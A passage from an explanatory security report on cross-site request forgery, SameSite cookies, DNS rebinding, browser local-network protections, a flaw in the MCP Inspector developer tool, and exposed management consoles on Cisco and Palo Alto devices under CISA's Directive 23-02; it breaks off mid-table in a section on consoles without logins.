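Khodayari and Pellegrino tracked the use of SameSite on the 500,000 most popular websites from June 2019 to March 2021, mainly through copies in the Internet Archive. By the end, 18.94% of sites used one of the three settings and 80.7% relied on the browser's default. The number of sites with a setting roughly tripled around the first rollout, rose by another 19% around the second, and then grew slowly. Most chose Lax (61,002 sites), while few chose Strict (1,854). Among the 1,000 most popular sites, however, the most common choice was None, at 18%. Large sites often depend on other sites for advertising and logins, so the new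 rule could disrupt them the most.

The paper's best-known figure is that the default affected about 19% of cross-site functions. The researchers created accounts on 211 popular sites and picked three cross-site requests from each, all of which relied on cookies with no SameSite setting. In February 2021 they found that 120 of these 633 functions no longer worked. The figure is a share of functions rather than websites, and 93 of the 120 broken functions were for advertising or tracking. Only one of the 81 functions for logging in through another company's account had failed, so developers seem to have repaired what their users would have noticed.

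The gaps in protection had several causes:

- Some sites still changed settings in response to GET requests, which Lax does not cover. On the 1,000 most popular sites, this was true of 721 of the 6,951 state-changing requests that the researchers identified, or about 10%.
- Chrome made a temporary exception for cookies less than two minutes old, so that logins through other companies would keep working. Because of this exception, six login providers, including Google and Facebook, weakened the default on 4,935 of the 10,000 most popular sites.
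- Developers made mistakes. On 9,951 of the 500,000 sites, desktop and mobile browsers received different settings for the same cookie, so that users of one kind had weaker protection.
- Some frameworks chose a weak setting for the developer. Of 25 popular frameworks, seven set Lax or Strict by default, 12 set nothing and left the choice to the browser, and six set None.

The last item shows that framework and browser protections can work against each other. A developer who used one of those six frameworks and never thought about SameSite would have been safer if the framework had left it unset.

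To see whether the gaps mattered, Khodayari and Pellegrino tried to forge a sample of 866 state-changing requests and succeeded with 16, on nine sites that included PayPal, IMDb and Mailchimp. They identified state-changing requests by the presence of an anti-forgery token, so all 866 came from forms that developers had tried to protect. In the 16 successful forgeries, neither the token nor the cookie rule stopped the request. The success rate of about 2% applies only to forms with a token, and would probably be higher for forms without one.

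Compagna and colleagues examined 20 of the 116 sites that had switched SameSite off for all their login cookies, which made them more likely to be vulnerable. They found at least one CSRF flaw on nine. An attacker could change a user's basic details on seven of those nine, the email address on three and the password on one. Three of the 20 sites offered an interface to other sites, which might explain why they disabled SameSite, but the researchers could see no reason for the other 17 to do so.

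Compagna and colleagues judged that SameSite works against the main form of CSRF if sites deploy it properly, but they disagreed with commentators who said Chrome's decision would end CSRF. SameSite does not help where a site has to accept requests from another site, such as a payment provider, or where an attacker makes the site's own scripts send the request. The researchers advised developers to keep their other defences for those cases and to stop using GET requests to make changes. Users could do little except keep their browsers up to date.

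### Why the rankings disagree

OWASP ranked CSRF fifth in its 2010 list of web application risks and eighth in 2013, then dropped it in 2017. According to Compagna and colleagues, OWASP's stated reason was "More frameworks offering secure-by-default settings and some form of protections". Yet MITRE's latest yearly ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, placed CSRF third.

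The OWASP and MITRE lists measure different things. OWASP draws heavily on tests of web applications, many of which companies built for their own use, and roughly measures how likely a tested application is to have a given flaw. MITRE groups CVE records by type of flaw and scores each type by combining the number of records with their severity. A bank that fixes a flaw in its own website seldom needs a CVE number, because nobody else has to install the fix, but a flaw in a small WordPress add-on gets one even if few people use the add-on. CSRF could therefore become rarer on websites in general even as researchers report it more often in add-ons.

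OWASP has also changed its categories. The blog post *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026) lists CSRF among the flaws that OWASP's 2025 edition groups under Broken Access Control, the top-ranked category, so CSRF has no entry of its own. Its inclusion there doesn't mean that it has become common again, since the category also contains many other flaws.

MITRE's own numbers need some care:

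| Edition | Rank of CSRF | Classifications as CSRF | Share of all classifications in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 1,094 | 4.00% |
| 2024 | 4 | 1,301 | 6.57% |
| 2025 | 3 | 1,750 | 6.18% |

The counts come from MITRE's *2024 key insights* (2024) and *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Between the last two editions, CSRF rose one place although its share of the total fell. Its larger jump, from ninth to fourth, came in a year when many records had no classification, so counts for most other flaws dropped. In 2025 the organisations that publish CVE records classified 67% of them, up from 53% the year before, and MITRE changed how it groups the results. Some of the growth from 1,094 to 1,750 therefore reflects better record-keeping.

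Much of the rest probably comes from WordPress. Patchstack and Wordfence, two security firms that specialise in WordPress, became leading sources of CVE records in 2025. The technology news site The Stack reports that the analyst Jerry Gamblin called this the "WordPress Effect". CSRF made up 19% of WordPress flaws in the first half of 2025, according to Patchstack's *2025 mid-year WordPress vulnerability report* (2025). Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists 251 CSRF flaws for the third quarter, making CSRF the third most common type.

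These percentages give CSRF's share of WordPress flaws, but we can only roughly estimate WordPress's share of all CSRF flaws. Wordfence's report for the fourth quarter (2026) lists another 224 CSRF flaws, which makes 475 in half a year, or about 950 a year. That would be a little over half of MITRE's 1,750. The two counts cover different periods, and Wordfence's may include flaws without a CVE number, so the true share could be well above or below this. It is still large enough to explain how CSRF can rank third without being widespread on large websites.

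The WordPress count has since fallen to 129 CSRF flaws in Wordfence's report for the first quarter of 2026, about half the figure of two quarters earlier, while missing-authorisation flaws (failures to check whether a user may perform an action) rose from 279 to 753. WordPress developers may have improved, or researchers may have turned to flaws that are easier to find or pay better, but the counts don't show which.

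### Fewer flaws, but no count of attacks

There is good evidence that attackers lost opportunities. Chrome's default removed the cookie from most forged requests within a few months, including on sites whose owners did nothing. OWASP's decision suggests that fewer tested websites have the flaw, and MITRE's ranking does not contradict this.

Evidence about incidents is much thinner. In 2008, Barth and colleagues described CSRF as widely exploited. Their main example was a Gmail flaw that an attacker had supposedly used to forward David Airey's email and take over his web domain, but Airey later repudiated the story, according to a footnote in the same paper. The router attacks of 2015 were real, but the reports are too isolated to show whether attacks rose or fell. Without a count of attacks from before the defences, nobody can calculate how many the defences prevented.

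The best evidence for recent years is CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. MITRE's 2025 list gives the number of CVE records of each type in the catalog, and the number for CSRF is zero, as it was in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024). Of the 28,336 classifications across the 25 types in the 2025 list, 123 are in the catalog. If attackers used CSRF flaws at that average rate, seven or eight of the 1,750 CSRF classifications would be there.

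The lack of entries for forged requests probably has several causes. The catalog may contain few flaws in small add-ons, since it also has no entries for missing authorisation, another common flaw in WordPress software. Forged requests are also hard to recognise afterwards, and attackers may have little interest in a method that needs a logged-in victim to open a page. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) rates over 68% of that year's WordPress flaws as low-risk for most site owners, because an attacker would need either an account or some action by a user.

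CSRF now appears to be rare among the flaws that attackers are known to use. The defences may be only part of the reason, since attackers of routers already preferred default passwords before browsers changed their cookie rules.

It is uncertain whether SameSite has reduced the opportunities for forged requests against routers. Both SameSite studies examined public websites. SameSite also applies only to cookies, so it does not protect routers that use basic authentication, as most of those Niemietz and Schwenk tested did.

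## Trusting requests because they come from inside the network

Withholding a cookie does not protect a console that doesn't require one. Some consoles in effect use network position as a credential, accepting any request from the home network, the office network or the same computer on the assumption that only the owner could have sent it.

Of the ten home routers that Niemietz and Schwenk tested, the Fritz!Box 2170 was the plainest example. It came with no login, and owners could add one only through a nearly hidden menu. Routers from D-Link, Belkin and Buffalo had an empty password. The researchers' test page restarted the D-Link router without logging in.

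Such designs overlook that a request can come from an owner's device without the owner choosing to send it. A router normally blocks connections from the internet, so the designers infer that a request from inside the network must come from a device in the house. Those devices belong to the owner, so they conclude that the owner chose the request.

### Strangers' pages in a trusted place

Suppose Maria's firewall accepted new rules from any office computer without a login. Her browser runs on one of those computers and runs scripts from every site she visits, so a script on a malicious site could make it send the firewall a forged request. That request would come from the same office address as Maria's own. The browser is again a confused deputy, but its authority now comes from its location on the network. The attacker therefore needs neither an open session nor the factory password that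 drive-by pharming relied on.

*Intent to Prototype and Ship*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, calls it reasonable for makers of such devices to have assumed that the internet could not reach them. That seems generous, since Watkins warned in 2001 that forged requests could reach servers behind a company's firewall. But browser makers share the blame. Internet standards have distinguished private from public addresses for over two decades, yet browsers have made little progress in keeping the two apart, as WICG's draft specification, *Local Network Access*, acknowledges.

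### DNS rebinding

An ordinary forged request can change a setting, but the same-origin policy still hides the console's reply. DNS rebinding removes that protection by making a site's name point to an internal address in DNS, the system that translates site names into numeric addresses.

*Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) explains that browsers use domain names to decide what counts as the same origin, but connect to IP addresses. The owner of a domain name chooses its address, so an attacker can point a name first to their own server, which delivers a page with a script, and then to a machine inside the visitor's network. Because the name has not changed, the browser treats the script and the internal machine as one origin and lets the script read the machine's replies.

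The attacker doesn't have to break into any DNS server. Digital signatures on DNS records don't stop the attack, because the attacker owns the domain name and can properly sign its records. Researchers described the first version of the attack in 1996.

A script that can read the replies defeats anti-forgery tokens, because it can load the settings page and copy the token. Jackson and colleagues noted that rebinding bypassed the updates router makers had issued against CSRF and script injection. However, browsers store cookies by site name, so Maria's browser would not send her firewall's cookie to the attacker's name, even while that name pointed to the firewall. Rebinding therefore threatens consoles that trust requests from inside the network or have a guessable password, but it does not give the attacker Maria's open session.

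To see how many browsers were vulnerable, the researchers bought advertisements on three nights in April 2007. Each advertisement tried to make the viewer's browser connect to a test server in their laboratory through a flaw in Flash Player, a browser add-on. It worked on 30,636 of 50,951 appearances, from 27,480 different internet addresses, or about 54 addresses per 100 appearances. At $0.0005 per appearance, the cost of borrowing 100,000 addresses would have been

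100,000 ÷ 0.54 × $0.0005 ≈ $93

The experiment measured how many browsers an attacker could use, but didn't measure how many home routers could then be reconfigured through them. Adobe has since fixed the flaw in Flash Player, so the price no longer applies.

Browsers already had a defence called pinning, in which the browser keeps using the first address it receives for a name. It failed partly because add-ons kept their own records of addresses. Strict pinning also breaks legitimate uses, such as when an employee joins the company's VPN and needs a familiar name to lead to an internal server.

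### What a console can check

Browsers send a Host header with each request, naming the site they are contacting, and a page's scripts cannot change it. During rebinding, the header contains the attacker's domain name, so a firewall can reject the request by checking the header for its own name.

Jackson and colleagues found this check inconvenient for home routers, because most had no record of their own configuration page's name. For home networks, they recommended a filter in the DNS resolver, the server that looks up names for local computers, so that it refuses to translate outside names into inside addresses. Their version was a 300-line program, and the open-source router projects OpenWrt and DD-WRT adopted similar protection. The filter helps only computers that use that resolver, but companies can enforce its use by blocking DNS traffic to other resolvers.

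A login also stops rebinding, even on the local network, if the owner has chosen a good password. HTTPS with a valid certificate does too, because the browser refuses to connect when the console's certificate doesn't match the attacker's domain name. This works only if the console doesn't also accept plain HTTP, which all ten routers tested by Niemietz and Schwenk used by default. And many local devices cannot obtain a certificate that browsers trust.

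The defences cover different threats:

| Defence | Forged request from another site | DNS rebinding | Another person on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-forgery token | Stops it | Fails, because the script can read the token | Fails |
| Host header check | Fails, because the request names the right console | Stops it | Fails |
| Login with a strong password | Stops it only if no session is open | Stops it | Stops them |
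| HTTPS only, with a valid certificate | Fails | Stops it | Stops them from reading traffic, but not from opening the console |

### Private Network Access: asking the device

All these checks depend on whoever makes the console or runs the network, but a browser can protect neglected devices, as SameSite did for neglected websites. Google's first attempt was Private Network Access, which had two parts.

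The first part stopped public pages loaded over plain HTTP from contacting private addresses. Google postponed it from Chrome 92 after compatibility risks emerged in a beta release. Chromium reported that some developers of web apps that control home devices found it incompatible with their work. The block arrived in Chrome 94 with a temporary opt-out for affected sites, according to Chrome for Developers' *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*.

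Those sites had to move to HTTPS to contact a device, but browsers generally forbid an HTTPS page to load anything over plain HTTP, and many devices offered only HTTP. Google kept extending the opt-out. Rigoudy and Luo, in *Private Network Access update*, announced that it would end in Chrome 109, then 114, then 117.

The second part was the preflight, a preliminary request that checked whether the device accepted contact from the public internet. Rigoudy (2021), in *Request for opinion*, reasoned that most devices on private networks probably don't expect such contact. Under enforcement, Chrome would block the connection unless the device returned the correct response. This is a secure default, but it prevents legitimate sites from working with any device whose maker hasn't added support for the preflight.

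Rigoudy and Luo reported in *Private Network Access* that Google withdrew the preflights in March 2022 after problems in Chrome 98. Cisco later warned customers that parts of its web interfaces might fail to load under the new rule and advised them to upgrade. Google then planned to enforce preflights from Chrome 130, but Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access on hold* announced another halt over compatibility problems.

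The plan stalled mainly because it required changes to equipment that people already owned. Chrome updates itself within weeks, but a router may never get the update it needs to respond to preflight requests.

### Local Network Access: asking the user

In March 2025, Chris Thompson's *Intent to Prototype* proposed a permission prompt instead. Chrome 142 introduced it on 28 October 2025, according to the login company Beyond Identity. When a public site tries to contact a device on the user's network or a program on the user's computer, Chrome asks the user to allow or block it. Old devices need no changes. If the user agrees, an HTTPS page can contact a device over plain HTTP, which Private Network Access had left some sites unable to do. Public pages loaded over plain HTTP cannot trigger the prompt, and Chrome rejects their local requests unless the site has a temporary exemption.

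Chrome treats a request as local if its hostname resolves to a local address (Chrome for Developers, 2025). A public page that uses DNS rebinding should therefore trigger the permission prompt too.

The permission prompt's coverage is still incomplete. The first version applied to requests from scripts, to items such as images, and to pages embedded in frames. It did not cover opening a console as a page of its own, so consoles still need protection against forged requests. It also left out WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections. Google moved WebSocket coverage from Chrome 144 to 147, partly because of concerns from businesses, according to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. Android apps that display web pages through the system's WebView component receive the permission automatically. Microsoft's Edge has had the prompt since version 143, according to Esri's *What to know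 about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). In July 2026, enforcement in Safari's engine was still in development and had no prompt to show users (WebKit, 2026).

Google's breakage estimates are low. Before the release, Chromium estimated that at most 0.004% of page loads would make local requests that the rule against plain HTTP still blocked. For WebSockets, Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) put local connections at roughly 0.1%, a figure that probably includes many sites checking visitors' computers for signs of fraud. Most of those connections would still work if the user agreed to a prompt.

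The estimates do not show how many attacks the prompt has stopped, which depends heavily on what users click. Chrome's wording is "Look for and connect to any device on your local network," according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. Many people first see it on a site they trust. UFV's *SharePoint / OneDrive Prompt to Access Local Network* tells users to click Allow for Microsoft's file services, and Beyond Identity gives the same advice for its login page. The storage company Box warns that one of its features stops working without the permission. This advice is reasonable, but it may teach people to approve the same prompt on a hostile site.

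Chrome 145 reduced the damage a careless click can do by splitting the permission into one for programs on the user's own computer and another for other devices on the network, such as the router. Previously, someone who let Box contact its own program on their computer also gave it access to the router.

### MCP Inspector

Developers of AI tools have recently repeated the mistake on a smaller scale by trusting requests from the same computer. MCP Inspector is a tool for testing software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. It consists of a web page where the developer works and a small proxy server that can start programs on the developer's computer.

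MCP Inspector versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy, according to INCIBE's advisory *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), which rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. The proxy trusted any request that reached it. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that a public website could therefore run programs on a developer's computer, even if the proxy accepted connections only from that computer. Attackers could also reach the proxy through DNS rebinding. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic in April 2025, about three weeks after another researcher had.

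Anthropic's fix added checks on the Host and Origin headers and a session token, which is a secret that the page must send with its requests. According to the tool's current documentation, from the Model Context Protocol project, an Origin check alone is not enough because a browser sends no Origin header when it first loads the Inspector's page, and that page contains the token. Without the Host check, an attacker could use rebinding to load the page and read the token.

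The Host check accepts "localhost", any numeric address, and names the user has approved. Numeric addresses are safe to accept because rebinding needs a name the attacker controls. A home router could apply the same rule, which would largely solve the difficulty Jackson and colleagues described in 2009.

INCIBE classifies the flaw as missing authentication, but Lumelsky calls it CSRF. So counts of CSRF records, such as MITRE's, can miss flaws that attackers exploit through forged requests.

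The Inspector's page itself was still vulnerable after the fix. GitLab (2025) published an advisory in September on a script injection flaw that let an untrusted server run commands on the developer's computer. The header checks did not stop the injected script because it ran inside the trusted page.

Related software had the same unsafe default. The protocol's official TypeScript toolkit left rebinding protection off until version 1.24.0, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*. The Go library mcp-go did not check the Host header before version 0.56.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026). That advisory appeared in August 2026, more than 17 years after Jackson and colleagues recommended the check.

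### One user and no internet connection

A workshop might have a measuring instrument connected by cable to a single laptop. The instrument has no internet access, only its owner uses it, and its console has no login.

A console that can be reached only by a cable from a laptop is still exposed if the laptop is also on Wi-Fi, because the laptop's browser can load a stranger's page and send that page's requests down the cable. Niemietz and Schwenk listed an internet connection among the conditions for attacking a device's console, but the browser's connection is enough, even if the device has none of its own. MCP Inspector was vulnerable even though it typically had one user and listened only on that user's computer.

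If the laptop stays offline and the owner opens no files from elsewhere, a request's arrival over the cable is reasonable evidence that the owner sent it, because nobody else's code can use the connection. But this may no longer hold once the owner joins a Wi-Fi network, which can happen at any time and which the instrument can't detect. Its maker should therefore include Host and Origin checks from the start. They require no effort from the owner, and together they protect against rebinding and forged requests from ordinary web pages.

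A console needs a password once other people or devices can reach it. On the Fritz!Box without a login, anyone connected to the home network could open the settings. The Inspector's documentation similarly permits developers to switch off the token only where nobody else can reach the tool, and Model Context Protocol provides no way to switch off the Origin check. On a shared network the console also needs encryption, or a neighbour on the same Wi-Fi may be able to read the password when the owner logs in.

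Network position is still worth checking when a console requires a password. If the console accepts logins only from inside the network, someone who has stolen the password must also find a way in.

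## Management pages reachable from the internet

Suppose a supplier asks Maria to open her firewall's console to the internet so that its technicians can help her from their own office. If she agrees, anyone in the world will be able to connect to the console, which only people and devices in her office could do before. The software and any flaws in it will stay the same.

How the owner sets up the device and the network determines whether a management page can be reached from the internet, and therefore how many people can try to exploit a flaw in its software. What an attacker can do depends on the flaw, which only the maker can repair. But the owner can take the page off the internet, even before anyone has found the flaw.

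*CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS*, by the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, rates a flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 if the firewall's management console accepts connections from the internet. The score falls to 5.9 if the console accepts them only from a jump box, a single computer that administrators have to log in to first.

### Why a strong password does not help

An authentication bypass lets an attacker skip the login. Palo Alto Networks classifies its flaw as a missing login check on a critical function. A long password doesn't stop such an attack, because the attacker never has to enter it. A one-time code from a phone doesn't help either if the console itself checks the code.

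On an exposed console, the login is often the only barrier between strangers and the settings. A bypass removes that barrier from every exposed device running the same software, including those whose owners chose good passwords. Attackers have used bypasses of this kind against three widely used products since 2023:

| | Cisco IOS XE | Palo Alto PAN-OS | Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center |
|---|---|---|---|
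| First public warning | 16 October 2023 | 8 November 2024 | 4 March 2026 |
| First fix | 22 October 2023 | 18 November 2024 | Early March 2026 |
| Exposed consoles | 67,445 to over 140,000 | About 11,000 | No count from Cisco |
| Compromised devices | Up to 41,983 | About 2,000 (disputed) | No count from Cisco |

### Cisco IOS XE, October 2023

IOS XE, the operating system of many Cisco routers and switches, includes a web console in its standard software. While resolving support cases, Cisco discovered that attackers were using a previously unknown flaw in the console to create administrator accounts. The attackers then used a second flaw to install an implant, a small program that accepts their later commands.

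Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for devices with the console and checked them for the implant. On 17 October, the day after Cisco's warning, Censys' *CVE-2023-20198* reported 67,445 exposed devices, of which 34,140 were compromised:

34,140 ÷ 67,445 ≈ 0.51

Five days before the first fix, attackers had therefore broken into about half of the exposed devices that Censys could find. The security firm Rapid7 (2023) mentioned an estimate of more than 140,000 exposed devices, which would lower the share to about a quarter.

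Censys counted 41,983 compromised devices the next day. It had widened its search, which may explain some of the increase. By 19 October the number had fallen to 36,541, as owners took consoles off the internet, disconnected devices or reset them. Most of the affected networks belonged to telecommunications companies that serve homes and businesses, and Censys concluded that the main victims were individuals and smaller organisations.

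Cisco told customers to switch off the web server on every internet-facing device or, if they needed it, to accept connections only from trusted addresses. It later said with "high confidence" that such address lists were effective. Owners had no other protection until the first fix came out on 22 October, and fixes for further versions took until the end of the month. CISA's *Guidance for Addressing Cisco IOS XE Web UI Vulnerabilities* (2023) repeated Cisco's advice and also told organisations to look for unexplained new accounts. Closing the console to the internet does not remove accounts that attackers have already created.

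Some owners did neither. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2025), counted more than 400 compromised devices in the country in late 2023 and still more than 150 in late October 2025. Restarting a device deletes the implant, but an attacker can install it again if the device is still exposed and unpatched. ASD believes attackers notice when an implant disappears and then return, including to devices whose owners ASD has already warned.

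### Palo Alto's PAN-OS, November 2024

PAN-OS is the software that runs Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. On 8 November 2024 the company heard a claim that the PAN-OS console had an unknown flaw, and it warned customers before it could confirm this. It observed attacks on 14 November and released fixes on 18 November, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the meantime, its *PAN-SA-2024-0015 Critical Security Bulletin* called restricting access to the console "the best recommended action". Customers could follow this advice before anyone outside the attackers' group knew how the attack worked.

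The number of PAN-OS consoles exposed to the internet fell from 11,000 on 10 November to about 2,700 on 20 November, according to SecurityWeek's *2,000 Palo Alto Firewalls Compromised via New Vulnerabilities*. The counts come from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans for vulnerable devices, which had also found about 2,000 compromised firewalls by 21 November.

Palo Alto Networks said the true number of compromised firewalls was smaller but did not give one. Shadowserver had a direct basis for its figure, because it had worked with Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity authority to identify traces of the attack that a remote scan can detect. The company also said that less than 0.5% of its customers' firewalls had an exposed console. That fits Shadowserver's count of exposed consoles:

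11,000 ÷ 0.005 = 2,200,000

If the 11,000 were less than 0.5% of the total, the company had more than 2.2 million firewalls in use, which is consistent with its spokesman's reference to "millions".

CPO Magazine (2024) compared the 2,000 compromised firewalls with the 2,700 still in Shadowserver's count and inferred a high rate of exploitation. But attackers may have broken into some firewalls before their owners took the console off the internet, and the 2,700 would exclude those. The compromised share could be as low as 18% (of the original 11,000) or as high as 74% (of the 2,700).

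CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 18 November. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-0012* (2024), federal agencies had until 9 December to follow the vendor's instructions and keep the console off untrusted networks, including the internet, so an agency that installed the fix but left the console exposed would not have complied.

### Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center, 2026

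Cisco's Firewall Management Center controls a company's Cisco firewalls from one place, so a break-in there can do more damage than one on a single firewall. In March 2026 Cisco disclosed CVE-2026-20079, an authentication bypass that gives an attacker full control of the machine running the console. A Cisco employee had found it during internal testing, and Cisco released a fix at once.

Unlike owners of IOS XE and PAN-OS devices, customers had a fix about five months before Cisco learned of any attacks, in August. On 31 July, Cisco (2026) added more urgent fixes and instructions for detecting a break-in. The advisory doesn't explain why more fixes were necessary, so it is unclear whether the March update fully protected customers.

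CISA put the flaw on its list on 9 September and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, compared with three weeks for PAN-OS. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Warned of Cisco Secure FMC Exploitation* (2026) reports that it was the third flaw in this product to reach the list in 2026. Attackers had used the other two before fixes existed. Cisco's research group, Talos, linked three groups, including criminals and state-sponsored attackers, to the attacks on CVE-2026-20079 and one of the other two flaws. One group had ties to the Russian state hackers known as Sandworm, and another to the Qilin ransomware.

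Cisco advised installing the update because no change of settings fixes the flaw. It added that the risk is lower if the console has no public internet access. For the two flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available, owners could do little besides cutting off that access.

### Directive 23-02

In June 2023, four months before the IOS XE attacks, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove exposed consoles. The order, Binding Operational Directive 23-02, covers seven classes of network equipment, from routers to server controllers, that can be managed over the public internet. It also applies to equipment that contractors run for an agency and to devices in small branch offices. It excludes cloud providers' consoles, national security systems, and some military and intelligence systems.

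An agency has 14 days to act after CISA notifies it of an exposed console or after it discovers one itself. CISA accepts two solutions:

- The agency can remove the console from the internet so that only its internal network can reach it. CISA recommends a separate network used only for management.
- The agency can put an access-control layer in front of the console. This is a separate system that decides on each connection before any of it reaches the console, for example by checking who the person is and asking for a second proof of identity.

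CISA prefers the access-control layer, part of an approach called zero trust, which doesn't trust a connection just because it comes from inside the network. Because the deadline is short, CISA accepts that agencies may find removal quicker as a first step. Most ways of blocking direct access count as removal, including a firewall rule or an internal address that is unreachable from the internet. An agency that cannot meet the deadline must send CISA a repair plan within the same 14 days.

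Attackers had compromised more than 34,000 IOS XE devices by the day after Cisco's warning, so fourteen days would be far too slow once an attack has begun. The directive can only work if agencies close consoles before anyone finds the next flaw. For that reason, it also requires agencies to have controls that protect newly installed devices from the start.

Within about two weeks of the directive, Censys (2023) examined the networks of more than 50 federal agencies and their subdivisions. It found hundreds of exposed devices of the kinds the directive covers, including nearly 250 web consoles. Some of these consoles were for Cisco, Fortinet and SonicWall equipment, and one router's console revealed details of an agency's wireless network.

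The number of machines in the study is less clear. Security Affairs reported that Censys had found more than 13,000 hosts (machines with an internet address) and concentrated on roughly 1,300 that were accessible online. Censys edited its description on 28 June, and its article now gives only the larger number. If each of the 250 web consoles ran on its own host, they would make up about 19% of 1,300 hosts or 2% of 13,000. Either way, several hundred devices needed attention.

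Later figures are scarce. In its review of 2023, CISA credited this directive and an earlier one on tracking equipment with the "remediation of hundreds of exposed" management interfaces, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA's 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure*. This suggests that agencies closed a similar number of consoles to the number Censys had found, but it doesn't show how many stayed open or how many new ones appeared. CISA must report on compliance every year to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office, but the directive doesn't require it to publish those reports.

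### Did removing exposure reduce break-ins?

There is a strong technical reason to expect it, since an attacker who can't connect to a console can't exploit any flaw in it, known or unknown. Cisco was confident in address lists because it had studied how the IOS XE attack worked.

Counts from before and after warnings are good evidence that owners respond. Shadowserver's count for PAN-OS fell by about 75% in ten days. CPO Magazine describes the remaining 2,700 firewalls as "vulnerable", while SecurityWeek calls them "internet-exposed", so some of the drop may reflect owners installing updates rather than taking consoles off the internet.

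Shadowserver saw attacks increase from 19 November, when more groups presumably joined in, and SecurityWeek reports that researchers had published working attack code. The larger wave could not reach any console that its owner had closed by 19 November. But counts are available only for 10 and 20 November, so it's impossible to say how many owners closed theirs in time.

Counts of compromised devices are harder to interpret because Censys and Shadowserver can only detect a break-in on a device they can reach from the internet. A firewall that an intruder entered from inside the network would not appear in their counts. A compromised router also drops out when its owner takes the console off the internet, even if the intruder's account is still there. The count would therefore fall as exposure fell, whether or not the victims had recovered.

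A fairer test would compare break-ins at similar organisations that ran the same software, some with exposed consoles and some without. Insurers are well placed to try this because they can scan their customers for exposed login pages and know which customers later file claims. A higher claim rate among customers with exposed pages would still only be a correlation. A company that leaves its firewall's console open may also be slow to install updates or careless with passwords, and those habits could cause the claims. Insurers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they want customers to reduce risks and some sell security services.

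The public record includes some counts of consoles closed at federal agencies, but no comparable count of break-ins before and after the directive. Removing exposure probably prevented attacks through these consoles, but without that count nobody can say how many. Attackers who lost access to a console may also have found another way into the same organisation, in which case total break-ins would have fallen by less than break-ins through consoles.

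### The gateway is exposed too

Maria still has to reach the firewall when she works from home. If she closes its console to the internet, she will probably connect through a VPN gateway, which must also accept connections from the internet. Attackers look for flaws in gateways too, so she may only have replaced one exposed system with another.

Much evidence supports this objection. CISA includes VPN concentrators among the devices whose consoles agencies must protect. According to the security vendor GajShield (2026), CISA listed the Firewall Management Center flaw on the same day as flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which many companies use for remote access, and in several products from the firewall maker Fortinet.

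A gateway still has a narrower job than a console. It has to control who gets in, but it doesn't have to show strangers any administrative functions. The PAN-OS attacks exploited a flaw in the management console of Palo Alto's firewalls, which can also serve as VPN gateways. The pages where staff log in to the VPN did not have the flaw, so a company that exposed only those pages was safe from these attacks. A company that had also enabled management on the same connection was vulnerable, because that put the console on the internet too.

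With a gateway in front, an outside attacker also needs to get past two barriers instead of one. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that attackers can break through the gateway and a 5% chance that they can bypass the console's login. If the two are independent, the chance that both barriers fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%, compared with 5% for the exposed console alone. These figures are invented, and the calculation depends heavily on independence. If the gateway and the console run on the same device or share software, a single flaw might open both. CISA therefore wants the access-control layer to be separate from the device it protects. Some devices can restrict access to their own consoles, but CISA treats this as an extra safeguard behind the separate one.

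Adding a gateway is less attractive for a small firm with one console. The firm would have to buy, configure and update another exposed device, and an attacker who broke into it might reach everything else in the office. A company with 50 consoles gains much more, because it can replace 50 exposed pages with one gateway that its staff watch closely and update first.

A console still needs its own defences after access to it is restricted. Some consoles have no login, so an intruder who gets through the gateway can use them, and a hostile website can still send requests through an administrator's browser. Before the PAN-OS fix was ready, Palo Alto Networks told customers who had already restricted access that they needed to do nothing more. Once it was ready, the company recommended that they install it too.

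## Missing, default and single-factor logins

Anyone who can reach a console still has to get past its login. An authentication bypass defeats the login through a flaw in the software, but a login can also fail when the software works exactly as its maker intended:

- The login may be missing, so that the console accepts whoever connects.
- The console may have a default password, which the maker set at the factory and which anyone can look up.
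- The console may have a single-factor login, where a private password is the only proof of identity. Whoever steals or guesses the password gets in.

Missing, default and single-factor logins need different remedies. Replacing a factory password fixes a default login, but it doesn't protect a console that requires no password. And if the password is the only factor, anyone who steals the new one can still log in.

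### Consoles with no login

Karl and colleagues carried out the fullest study of missing logins. They examined the five most popular open-source products in each of five categories: content management systems, cluster managers, build servers (which compile and install new code), notebooks (web pages for writing and running code), and control panels for servers and databases. Of the 25 products, 18 could end up open to anyone. Nine were unsafe by default, four had been unsafe in older versions, and five became unsafe if the owner changed a setting.

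Content management systems lack a login only during installation. WordPress, for example, lets the first visitor to a new site choose the administrator's password, so an attacker who arrives before the owner can take over the site. Joomla restricted this in 2017 by requiring anyone who installs it with a database on another machine to first delete a randomly named file from the server, which a stranger cannot do.

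On 3 June 2021 the researchers scanned about 3.5 billion internet addresses in 22 hours. They only loaded pages and did not run anything on the machines they found. About 2.5 million hosts ran one of the 18 products, and 4,221 of those were open. The share depended heavily on the product's default:

| Product | Default setting | Hosts found | Open hosts | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Unsafe | 893 | 657 | 73.6% |
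| Hadoop | Unsafe | 923 | 556 | 60.2% |
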